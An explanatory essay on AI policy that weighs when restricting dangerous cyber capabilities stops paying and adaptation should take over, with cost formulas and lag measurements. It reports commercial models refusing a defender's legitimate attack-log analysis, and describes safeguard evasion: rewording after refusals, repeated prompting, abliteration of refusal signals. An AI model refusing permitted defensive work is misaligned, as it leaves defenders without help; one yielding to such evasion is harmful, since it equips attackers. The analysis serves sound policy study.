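# Deciding when a dangerous capability has spread too far for prevention to pay

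## Prevention, diffusion and adaptation

Some technologies give people who would misuse them a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or forging a photograph of a real person. Governments and the firms that build the technology can try to keep the ability from spreading, or prepare society for a world in which many people have it. They usually do some of both, and the right balance shifts because a restriction usually prevents less and has greater drawbacks as the ability spreads. The United States had to decide when restrictions on encryption software and computer exports were no longer worth keeping before artificial intelligence (AI) raised the same problem. AI has made it urgent again because a new ability in one company's model tends to appear within months in models that anyone can download.

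On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Anthropic gave access only to eleven partner organisations and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that defenders could start repairing their systems first. The company expected such abilities to spread before long, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

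By September, about five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had published GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that this model too can build complete working attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The team works at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but a US government testing centre had singled out GLM-5.3's hacking ability in its own assessment twelve days earlier. In the meantime, the defenders with early access had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

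In June, Tom Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments should put less effort into mandating guardrails and banning exports of the best models, and more into securing public and private computer systems, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". He was responding to the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *statement on the AI shift in cyber risk*, in which officials from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States told organisations to patch faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who can reach critical ones and rehearse for breaches. The statement lists only defensive measures; the conclusion that restriction has failed is Uren's. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that Washington and the industry pour resources into restricting access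 and underfund work that would help societies withstand attacks, though it accepts that keeping malicious actors out "may yet be part of the solution". Anthropic has kept its restriction but loosened it in steps. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access to its strongest models, with fewer requests blocked.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

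A *capability* is a specific thing that a tool or AI model enables someone to do, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. "Hacking" is too broad to count as one. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from those who first had it to many other users. *Prevention* covers measures that block or delay access to the capability, such as withheld release, safeguards, licensing and export controls. *Adaptation* covers measures that reduce the harm the capability does, taking its spread as given. *Resilience* is a society's capacity to adapt to harm, withstand it and recover from it.

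How a developer releases a model affects how much control it keeps over the model's use. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a request into an answer. With a *closed model*, the file stays on the developer's servers. Users send requests and receive answers, and the developer can log and screen the traffic, ban customers, repair failed safeguards or switch the model off. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and modify it.

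Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, removes or weakens all of those controls at once. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Monitoring and bans work only while users reach the model through the developer. Training a model to refuse harmful requests survives publication in principle, but a user who has the weights can often train the refusals away easily. AISI's testers seldom needed to do so. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but asking again a few times was enough. A developer who later discovers a danger can take the file off its own website, but copies on private machines will keep working.

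A laboratory that wrongly withholds a model can therefore correct the mistake by publishing it later, but it cannot undo publication. This alone does not justify withholding, because open weights have real uses. AISI lists private hosting that sends no data to the provider, adaptation to special tasks, a stable base that no company can alter or retire, and some kinds of safety research. Withheld weights can also spread through theft or leaks. Somebody leaked Meta's Llama model online a week after Meta had offered it to researchers on request.

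### Where prevention ends and adaptation begins

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) place each measure on a causal chain from the making of an AI system to the damage it does. Their worked example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends fraudulent messages tailored to particular people in order to get into an organisation's systems. The table shows each step of this example and the measures that act just before it.

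| Step | In the phishing example | Measures that act just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a general-purpose model that can write such messages | Prevention: leave the ability out, or train the model to refuse |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to many users | Prevention: release it in stages, offer it only as a monitored service, cut off abusers |
| Use | A criminal automates messages to a firm's staff | Adaptation (avoidance): make staff names and contact details hard to find; threaten credible punishment |
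| Initial harm | The messages work, and the criminal reaches sensitive files | Adaptation (defence): train staff, flag suspicious mail, let very few people open the files |
| Impact | The criminal sells an arms manufacturer's files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die | Adaptation (remedy): plant false documents among the real ones; discourage staff with unwritten know-how from working for that state |

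Interventions up to and including diffusion aim to change which capabilities exist or who has them. Bernardi and colleagues call these interventions "capability-modifying"; they are prevention in the terms used above. Interventions from use onward leave the capabilities and who has them unchanged.

Avoidance measures count as adaptation rather than prevention because they don't affect who holds the AI model, even though they deny a would-be attacker something. A firm that hides its staff directory, for example, makes the crime harder to commit but doesn't restrict access to the model. Publishing a model's weights can make a rule about access to it ineffective overnight, while hiding the directory still withholds the same information. Anyone deciding which measures to give up when a capability spreads therefore needs to know which ones depended on its scarcity.

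Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement prevention, as flood defences complement cuts in carbon emissions. They favour shifting emphasis towards adaptation partly because prevention is imperfect and partly because it hinders honest users. Removing virology from a model might hinder a bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease. The companion essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites motor traffic as an encouraging precedent, in which road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, enforced speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. The precedent is less encouraging about speed, because cars had been killing people for decades by then, whereas defenders against GLM-5.3 had five months.

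### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The best-known account of why prevention should weaken with time is *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board. She starts from two cost trends. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls steeply.

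A policy can therefore have either of two targets. A *frontier target* is the most capable systems at any date, whatever they can do. Those systems need the most computing power, so few organisations can build them, and a government can keep track of those few. A *fixed-capability target* is one dangerous level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack the US power grid. Reaching that level may be very expensive at first, but it gets cheaper every year while the danger stays the same. Most fears about misuse concern fixed capabilities, because a terrorist can use an older model if it is good enough.

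Figures collected by Bernardi and colleagues support Toner's view. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By another estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 by 2024. Models also get cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of hacking tasks at $12.50 each for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later, counting only tasks that both models solved every time.

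Toner illustrates the consequence with a hypothetical in which advances in technology keep reducing the amount of uranium, and the degree of enrichment, that a small nuclear bomb requires. At first inspectors would need to watch only large stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, which is one reason controls on it have remained workable. With AI, Toner writes, what once required a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

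A policy instrument that suits one target can be useless for another. Export controls on advanced chips cannot stop someone from running eight of them in a basement, but they have a much better chance of limiting how many actors can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a cluster for training frontier models may contain.

### The adaptation buffer

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees with them about the danger but doubts that such a regime could work for longer than a couple of years. Toner also disagrees with the many supporters of open models who conclude that there is nothing more to discuss because restriction will fail. If a dangerous capability is going to spread, the time before it does is valuable. Toner calls this time the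 *adaptation buffer*. It opens when people can clearly see a particular capability coming and closes when the capability is widely available.

Limited restrictions and better forecasting can both lengthen the buffer. Restrictions can make it end later, and Toner supports the existing practice in which companies keep the newest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Forecasting can make it start earlier. In the Mythos case, the buffer was roughly five months, counting from Anthropic's announcement to the arrival of GLM-5.3, and an earlier public warning would have lengthened it without delaying any model. On this account, prevention is worthwhile chiefly because of what defenders do with the delay. The 10,000 vulnerabilities measure only how much of that work had begun, because a flaw must still be repaired after it is found.

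One objection is that defenders need no special effort because they will always have better models than the attackers. Toner grants that this can help in some cases and treats it as one part of using the buffer. But the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warn about operational systems with long update cycles, which is a reason for caution. Even if a model can write a fix in an afternoon, a water company may still take a year to install it.

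Toner concedes a more serious difficulty, which is that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard. Somebody may also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case there would be hardly any buffer. Toner claims only that using the buffers that do occur is a better bet than trying to hold a capability back indefinitely.

The argument and the question of when prevention stops being worthwhile both concern misuse by people. Toner excludes the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, reasoning that societies have long experience with people misusing new tools but none with machines more capable than their makers. Bernardi and colleagues also apply their chain to loss of control, but a policy of waiting and adjusting is much harder to defend there.

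### Different windows for different attackers

The *prevention window* is the period in which the benefits of further prevention outweigh its burdens. It need not coincide with the adaptation buffer. A very burdensome restriction may not be justified even while a capability is scarce, whereas a light one can remain justified once experts have the capability but novices still lack it.

Uren's own evidence shows that the window for prevention closes at different times for different capabilities. Security researchers at OALABS obtained the working files of a young man in Addis Ababa who had broken into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His prompts were vague and his skills modest. He told the models that he was doing authorised security testing, and in more than 1,000 sessions they flagged ten violations between them, which he got round by rewording.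 Uren judges that by June an open-weight model running on the man's own computer could have done the same work, so the window had probably closed for routine break-ins by people of modest skill. But Uren also reports that open-weight models could not yet run a fully automated campaign. Calling the debate moot in June was premature for the capability that had started it, because a model comparable to Mythos became downloadable only some months later and defenders were using the interval.

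The length of the delay also differs by task. AISI's July 2026 estimate was four months on short exercises and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, while Barry used a combined index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Attackers differ even more than tasks do. Rules about who may use a model matter little to a government that can train or steal one, but a great deal to someone who depends on a commercial service. In biology, Toner thought the buffer period had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Toner's suggested measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would still obstruct a novice who had downloaded the model.

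Some hacking tasks are still beyond what open-weight models have been shown to do. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a closed Anthropic model from June, on three simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. The two models performed about equally, and neither completed the hardest network. A laboratory whose closed model does complete it will face the April decision again, this time about a more advanced capability.

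## Calculating when prevention stops paying

A laboratory or government that faces this choice has to compare what a restriction still achieves with what it costs, and four quantities are enough for a rough answer. *Expected harm* is the damage that a capability would do in a year if nobody restricted it, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The *stopping share* is the fraction of that harm which the restriction still prevents. *Defensive value* is the worth of the protective work that people do in the time the restriction buys. The *cost* covers the benefits that honest users lose, the expense of enforcement and any slowing of defence. Keeping the restriction pays as long as

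> (stopping share × expected harm) + defensive value > cost

where every amount of money is a yearly rate. The inequality is this reference's own simplification, and no published model takes exactly this form. Rearranging it gives the *break-even stopping share*, the level below which the restriction is no longer worth keeping:

> break-even stopping share = (cost − defensive value) ÷ expected harm

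### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a hacking capability would do $1 billion of harm a year, restricting it costs $300 million a year, and defenders use the delay to do work worth $100 million a year. The break-even share of harm prevented is (300 − 100) ÷ 1,000, or 20%. Suppose also that the restriction stops 80% of the harm at first, and that this share halves every four months as attackers find other ways to get the capability. It falls to 40% after four months and 20% after eight, so the prevention window closes after eight months. The restriction still prevents harm at a rate of $200 million a year at that point, but this no longer exceeds its cost minus the value of the defensive work.

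For any steady rate of decline, the length of the window is

> halving time × log₂(starting share ÷ break-even share)

Doubling the expected harm lengthens the window by only one halving time, which is four months in this example, while doubling the halving time doubles the window. Measuring how quickly attackers find substitutes can therefore matter more than refining the estimate of harm.

The eight-month answer applies only if the government can lift the restriction on any day. A government that can only renew it for a full year must use the average share of harm the restriction will stop over that year, which at this rate of decline is about 42% of the share on the day of renewal. Renewal is then worthwhile only while the restriction stops at least 48% of the harm, and the share falls below that after three months. The same restriction is therefore worth keeping for longer if officials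 can review it monthly instead of yearly.

The cost of prevention may also rise as the capability spreads. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a government determined to keep AI capabilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable closed models, and would end up licensing what companies may release. If the yearly cost in the example were $600 million, the break-even share would be 50%, and prevention would stop being worth its cost in under three months.

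### Rare disasters

Many of the harms people most want to prevent are unlikely but enormous. A 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss is an expected harm of $10 billion a year. With the same cost and defensive value as before, the break-even share drops to 2% and the window lasts about 21 months. But nobody knows that the chance is 1%. A decade without such a loss would also be likely if the yearly chance were 0.1%, and the break-even share and window would then be very different.

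| Yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss | Expected yearly harm | Break-even share | Length of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 million | Above 100% | Restriction never pays |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | 20% | 8 months |
| 1% | $10 billion | 2% | 21 months |
| 10% | $100 billion | 0.2% | 35 months |

Each tenfold increase in the estimated probability of disaster adds about 13 months, so careful people who disagree only about that probability can differ by years on how long to keep the restriction. The longer windows also assume that the stopping share keeps halving smoothly down to 2% or less. Nobody could check this, and the share might level off instead. If a tenth of the harm came from people who never found another route, the restriction would remain worthwhile indefinitely at a 1% yearly chance of disaster, while at 0.1% the levelling-off would make no difference. For a possible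 catastrophe, the main question is therefore whether some group of attackers will stay shut out.

The results of a much fuller model are also sensitive to its assumptions. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies for a laboratory with a dangerous model: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, each policy was best in some, and controlled access was best in 18%. That figure fell to 8% when Commey narrowed the range of each assumption and rose to 32% when Commey widened the ranges. The percentages depend on the ranges chosen and don't measure how likely a policy is to be right.

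### Which attackers a restriction still stops

A single stopping share can hide large differences between attackers. The table below divides the $1 billion of yearly harm in the worked example among novices, criminal groups and states. The figures are again invented, and they give the same overall stopping share of 80% at the start and 20% after eight months.

| Attacker | Expected yearly harm | Share stopped at the start | Share stopped after eight months | Harm still prevented, per year |
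|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | $300 million | 100% | 50% | $150 million |
| Criminal groups | $500 million | 90% | 10% | $50 million |
| States | $200 million | 25% | 0% | None |
| All | $1 billion | 80% | 20% | $200 million |

By the eighth month, the restriction does nothing about states and little about criminal groups, but it still prevents half of the harm from novices. A broad restriction at $300 million a year now only breaks even. A narrower measure that kept out the same novices for $50 million a year would still be well worth its cost, because it would prevent $150 million of harm. Safeguards built into an open-weight model might be such a measure. Commey assumes that sophisticated users can remove them and shows that they can still be worthwhile if they deter enough casual users. How many they deter is uncertain, because most novices could repeat a refused request, as AISI's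 testers did.

People have long asked whether attackers would get a capability even if the research behind it weren't published. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) calls this *counterfactual possession*. An attacker might make the discovery independently, learn it from another attacker or read it in somebody else's publication. Publication also only helps attackers who can understand and apply what they read. The people it helps most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

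Which attackers fall in the zone depends on the material. A deep scientific insight that only a handful of people could have reached helps even very capable attackers. Ready-made attack code extends the zone down to people with hardly any skill. Model weights help those who could not afford to train a model. Looking only at the ends of the scale is misleading, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn in particular against "cherry-picking the most capable actors". If a state can build its own model, the restriction won't stop that state, but this is weak evidence about whether it would stop a gang, and weaker still about a novice.

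Commey's results support this, at least within the model's assumptions. The share of combinations in which controlled access was the best policy fell from 25% when sophisticated attackers were slowest to find substitutes to 13% when they were fastest. It rose from 3% when casual misuse was least harmful to 38% when it was most harmful. Commey also shows, in a simplified version of the model, that publication can do more good than control once sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than a certain rate. But if casual misuse or permanent losses are bad enough, there is no such threshold, and control remains better however quickly those attackers find substitutes.

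Shevlane and Dafoe would leave one part of counterfactual possession out of the decision, namely the possession that would result from other researchers' publications. Researchers often excuse a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, everyone publishes, and each can truthfully say that it made no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make. The stopping share does count other people's releases, so researchers could use it to justify the same excuse. How to treat those releases depends on who is deciding. A government should take as given the releases of foreign laboratories that it cannot influence, but not those of domestic laboratories that it could bind with the same rule.

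### What defenders do with the delay

Delay has no defensive value if nobody uses the time to prepare. In the worked example, removing the $100 million of defensive work raises the break-even share from 20% to 30% and shortens the window from eight months to under six.

Software security has long used delays of this kind. People who find a flaw commonly tell the product's maker first and publish later, usually after 90 days. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner who sets the maker's deadline. The best deadline in such a model leaves enough time to write a repair but not so much that the maker can put off starting. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites evidence from a 2010 study that public disclosure makes companies issue repairs sooner. An open-ended restriction on an AI model lacks this pressure. Announcing when early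 access will end, or when a comparable open-weight model will probably arrive, may help defence more than extending the restriction without an end date.

Even diligent defenders may be too slow, because the value of a head start depends on their speed relative to the attackers'. Commey gives a formula for the chance that chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If deployment takes two years on average and attackers need three months on average, a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time. An endless head start would barely improve those odds, because attackers have usually found a substitute long before the protection is ready. Under Commey's baseline values, deployment takes about five months, attackers need about a year, and a one-year head start would succeed about 70% of the time.

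In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) calculate how long a head start for defenders should last. In their model, a laboratory gives a new AI system to defenders first and to everybody else after a chosen delay. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit. When both sides always received the newest system together, moving from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks by about a quarter and left defenders hardly better off. Giving defenders Mythos Preview early cut attacks by about a fifth, because they then had better tools than the attackers.

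The model's best delay for Mythos was 24 weeks, close to the five months that defenders actually had, but the agreement is probably luck. With one vulnerability in the model instead of two, the best delay is 12 weeks. A panel of AI-simulated experts supplied the estimates of what each system can do, and Landolt and colleagues deliberately chose a penalty for delay that made an intermediate answer possible. The model also assumes that attackers stay a generation behind until the laboratory publishes, and therefore that nobody else releases a comparable system before then. The preference for early access looks more robust than the 24-week figure, since it held in at least 80% of the trials that varied the estimates.

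A restriction can also do defenders more harm than good. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent and wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. This was one incident, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen. But it shows that a rule meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders, who may be less willing than criminals to get around it by stealing a model or using a false identity.

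More generally, Commey's central result is that restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do. This doesn't settle whether to publish, because publication also equips casual attackers who had no substitute, but it does mean that defensive value can be negative. Suppose that in the worked example the $300 million covers only lost benefits and enforcement, and that blocked defenders lose $200 million of protection a year while others gain $100 million. The net defensive value is then −$100 million, the break-even share is 40%, and the window closes after four months. To avoid double counting, slowed defence enters the calculation only once, either as a cost or as a deduction from defensive value. Giving verified defenders access can avoid much of this loss while keeping the restriction for everyone else.

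### When to begin adaptation

The date to end prevention and the date to begin adaptation are different, and confusing them is expensive. Prevention should end when the stopping share reaches break-even. Adaptation should begin early enough to be finished by then:

> latest start of adaptation = closing date of the window − time adaptation takes

Suppose a programme to replace outdated hospital computers takes 18 months, and an open-weight model will match a closed one six months after the closed one appears. If restricting the closed model loses its value when the open-weight model arrives, the programme has to start 12 months before the closed model appears. Waiting for a laboratory to demonstrate the capability would leave hospitals exposed for a year. AISI's estimates of the lag for hacking are also about six months, so slow defensive work could realistically face this problem.

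The formula gives a latest date, and often a lenient one. In the worked example, four-fifths of the harm is getting through by the time the window closes. With the $1 trillion disaster, the window closes at 21 months, so under the formula an 18-month programme could start three months after the capability appears. By the time it finished, the restriction would be stopping almost nothing. The bigger the possible loss, the less sense it makes to aim for the closing date. A better target is the date when the attackers who matter most are likely to have the capability.

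The hospital programme could wait until Toner's adaptation buffer opens only if the clear forecast came a year before the capability. Forecasts that early will sometimes be wrong and lead to money being spent on the wrong defences. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay favours work that helps wherever an attack comes from, such as testing the security of schools, hospitals and small government agencies that cannot do it themselves. This work needs no forecast of a particular capability, so it can start first, and specialised measures can follow when the threat is clearer.

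Successful adaptation also makes prevention stop paying sooner. If better defences halved the expected harm in the worked example to $500 million, the break-even share would double to 40% and the restriction would stop paying after four months instead of eight. A government that has prepared well can therefore lift a restriction earlier than one that hasn't.

### Stopping too early and stopping too late

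Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and economists have studied irreversible choices since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty about environmental damage can reduce the net benefit of the activity causing it, so an efficient policy will generally restrict that activity somewhat. The standard illustration is a tract of wild land. Its owner can preserve it now and develop it later, but cannot restore it once it is developed, so developing it now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of that chance an *option value*.

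*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now is worth $300, which is the $1,100 present value of expected sales minus the $800 cost. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now has a positive expected value, because waiting avoids the case in which it owns a factory that makes widgets worth only $50. But waiting also forgoes a year of sales, so if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once.

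Publishing a dangerous model resembles building the factory. Waiting a few more months may show whether criminals are using similar models or whether the repairs have worked. If that information were worth $50 million a year in the worked example, it would go on the same side of the inequality as defensive value. The break-even share would fall from 20% to 15%, and the window would last nearly ten months instead of eight.

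However, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the option has value only if the decision-maker learns by waiting and can still postpone the choice. If nobody studies a restriction, keeping it in place produces no new information. Once a rival has published comparable weights, withholding one's own preserves very little of the option's value. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason for caution while a capability is new and scarce, but becomes a poor reason to keep a restriction once the capability has spread.

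Fisher treats the environmental option value as equivalent to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's option value for investment. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the two. The environmental version measures what a decision-maker gains by learning if the land stays preserved, while the investment version measures the net gain from preserving it. Similarly, a laboratory can show that it would learn something by withholding a model without showing that withholding it has a net benefit.

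Restrictions can also have effects that are hard to undo. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two opposing kinds of irreversibility. Environmental damage may be permanent, which favours acting before all the evidence is in. But a policy commits society to spending that it cannot recover, which favours waiting. A licensing system for AI models would have such costs in staff, legal powers and abandoned products, and researchers could not recover the years they spent without a useful tool.

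In the worked example, lifting the restriction at eight months is right if expected harm is $1 billion a year, and lifting it at 21 months is right if expected harm is $10 billion a year. Lifting it at eight months when the higher figure is correct loses about $640 million. Keeping it until 21 months when the lower figure is correct wastes about $135 million. If these were the only options, keeping the restriction would have the lower expected loss whenever the higher figure had more than about a 17% chance of being right.

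That comparison is too favorable to prevention in one respect, because it assumes that defenders work equally hard under either policy. Hospitals and ministries may put off the repairs if a restriction appears to be holding. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that a single breakthrough in cheap training could then defeat the restriction and do more damage because nobody had prepared. If keeping the restriction for the extra 13 months also delayed defensive work worth $500 million, the two errors would cost about the same.

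## How AI capabilities reach open-weight models, and how the delay is measured

A restriction on an AI model loses much of its value once attackers can download another model that does the same job. The *lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about ten. They differ partly because open-weight models are closer to the frontier at some tasks than at others, but much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the lag.

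### Cheaper training and cheaper use

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why capabilities spread even when nobody shares them. Cheaper chips and more efficient training methods let more organisations reach a given level of performance, which they call the *access effect*. The same improvements let the leading laboratories build a better model on the same budget. This *performance effect* keeps them ahead while their older capabilities spread.

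Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that needs $100 million of computing today would need about $17 million in a year and less than $3 million in two years, even if chip prices stayed the same. By then, a laboratory that kept spending $100 million would be training models that would have cost $3.6 billion at the start.

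Models also get cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. But an attacker who switches to a cheaper model may give up some ability. When AISI tested models on a simulated company network, one long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far into the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

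Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding by Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson that models small enough to run at home, on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, match frontier performance after a delay of 6 to 12 months. They add that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer.

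The open-weight models closest to the frontier need far more than a gaming card. The card in that estimate holds models of up to about 40 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in July 2025, has about a trillion. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) on rented data-centre chips. An attacker can rent such chips too, but the rental company may notice and refuse. Once a model of the same ability fits on a card in the attacker's own computer, there is no rental company to refuse. A capability can therefore reach well-equipped users months before it reaches everyone else.

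### Copying and improving models

Falling costs make a capability affordable, but people can download it only after somebody trains a model that has it and publishes the weights. Since 2025, Chinese companies have done most of this. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key open-weight releases since 2023. Of the ten dated between January 2025 and August 2026, nine are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

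Developers can shorten the work by training a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called *distillation*. This saves much of the work of discovering how to produce such answers, but the new model can learn only what appears in them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses this limit to explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on a general index of ability but poorly on a test of exploit-building. On the general index, it was about three months behind the best closed models when it came out in July 2026. The exploit test was run by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, and its most serious outcome is making a target run whatever code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 failed to achieve this on all 41 samples, while the most capable models succeeded on 20 of 41 on average.

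The proposed explanation is that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attack code, so a developer who collected Claude's answers would get very few examples of it. The US models were tested with their outer filters switched off, so they showed skills that outsiders almost never see. If this explanation is right, a closed model's filters not only block the customer's request but also keep the skill out of other companies' training data. This is still a conjecture, and Moonshot may simply have put less effort into exploits. The protection also can't last long if a developer can teach a model the same skills in another way.

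Zhipu improved GLM-5.2, a model anyone could already download, within weeks. According to the release page for *GLM-5.3*, the new model has the same base, and every improvement came from further training. The company writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and that scores on exploitation tests more than doubled. Someone who judged GLM-5.2 tolerable in June would have been right about the model as released, but not about what a skilled team could make of it by August. Few criminals have Zhipu's staff, data or chips, but they can use the improved model once any one organisation trains and publishes it.

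Users can also get more out of a model without changing it, by improving the software that gives it instructions, tools and repeated prompts to continue, or by letting it work longer. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research tested how long a hacking task models can handle, measured by the time the task takes a person. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3 hours with a limit of two million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours with ten million. Even an instruction about the format of the answer can matter. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without the one its developer supplied.

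Users can also change a model's safeguards. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no malicious wording. An attacker with the weights could also find and suppress the internal signal associated with refusing, a method known as *abliteration*. CAISI tested only prompts and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

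Theft would be the fastest route, because a thief who copied a closed model's weights would have its full capabilities immediately. Meta's Llama leaked publicly, but a government or gang that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Published estimates of the lag compare known release dates, so they would not include a secret theft.

### How to compute a lag

The simplest method, used by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index that combines many tests. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days, measured from the day Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score.

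By 3 December the same comparison gave 93 days. Neither Kimi nor Fable 5.1 had changed, but 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The earlier figure of 64 days is the lag at release, which measures how long it took before anyone could download this level of ability. The 93-day figure measures how old the best downloadable ability was on 3 December. The lag at release is the relevant measure of how long a restriction held, provided no earlier open-weight model had reached that level.

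An average can mix up the lag at release with the lag between releases. Suppose that open-weight developers publish a new leading model every four months, and that each one matches a closed model released two months earlier. The lag is two months at every release but grows to six months before the next one, so someone who measured it every day would report an average of four months.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the best open-weight model on Epoch's combined index and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Benchmark scores are noisy, so they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the scores and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months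 by this test, and six months if they required the open-weight model's actual estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

So a third of the longer figure depends on what counts as a tie. The lenient rule suits a hospital that needs to know when attackers might have caught up. Someone who wants good evidence that they have, such as an official deciding whether to end a restriction, would do better with the strict rule.

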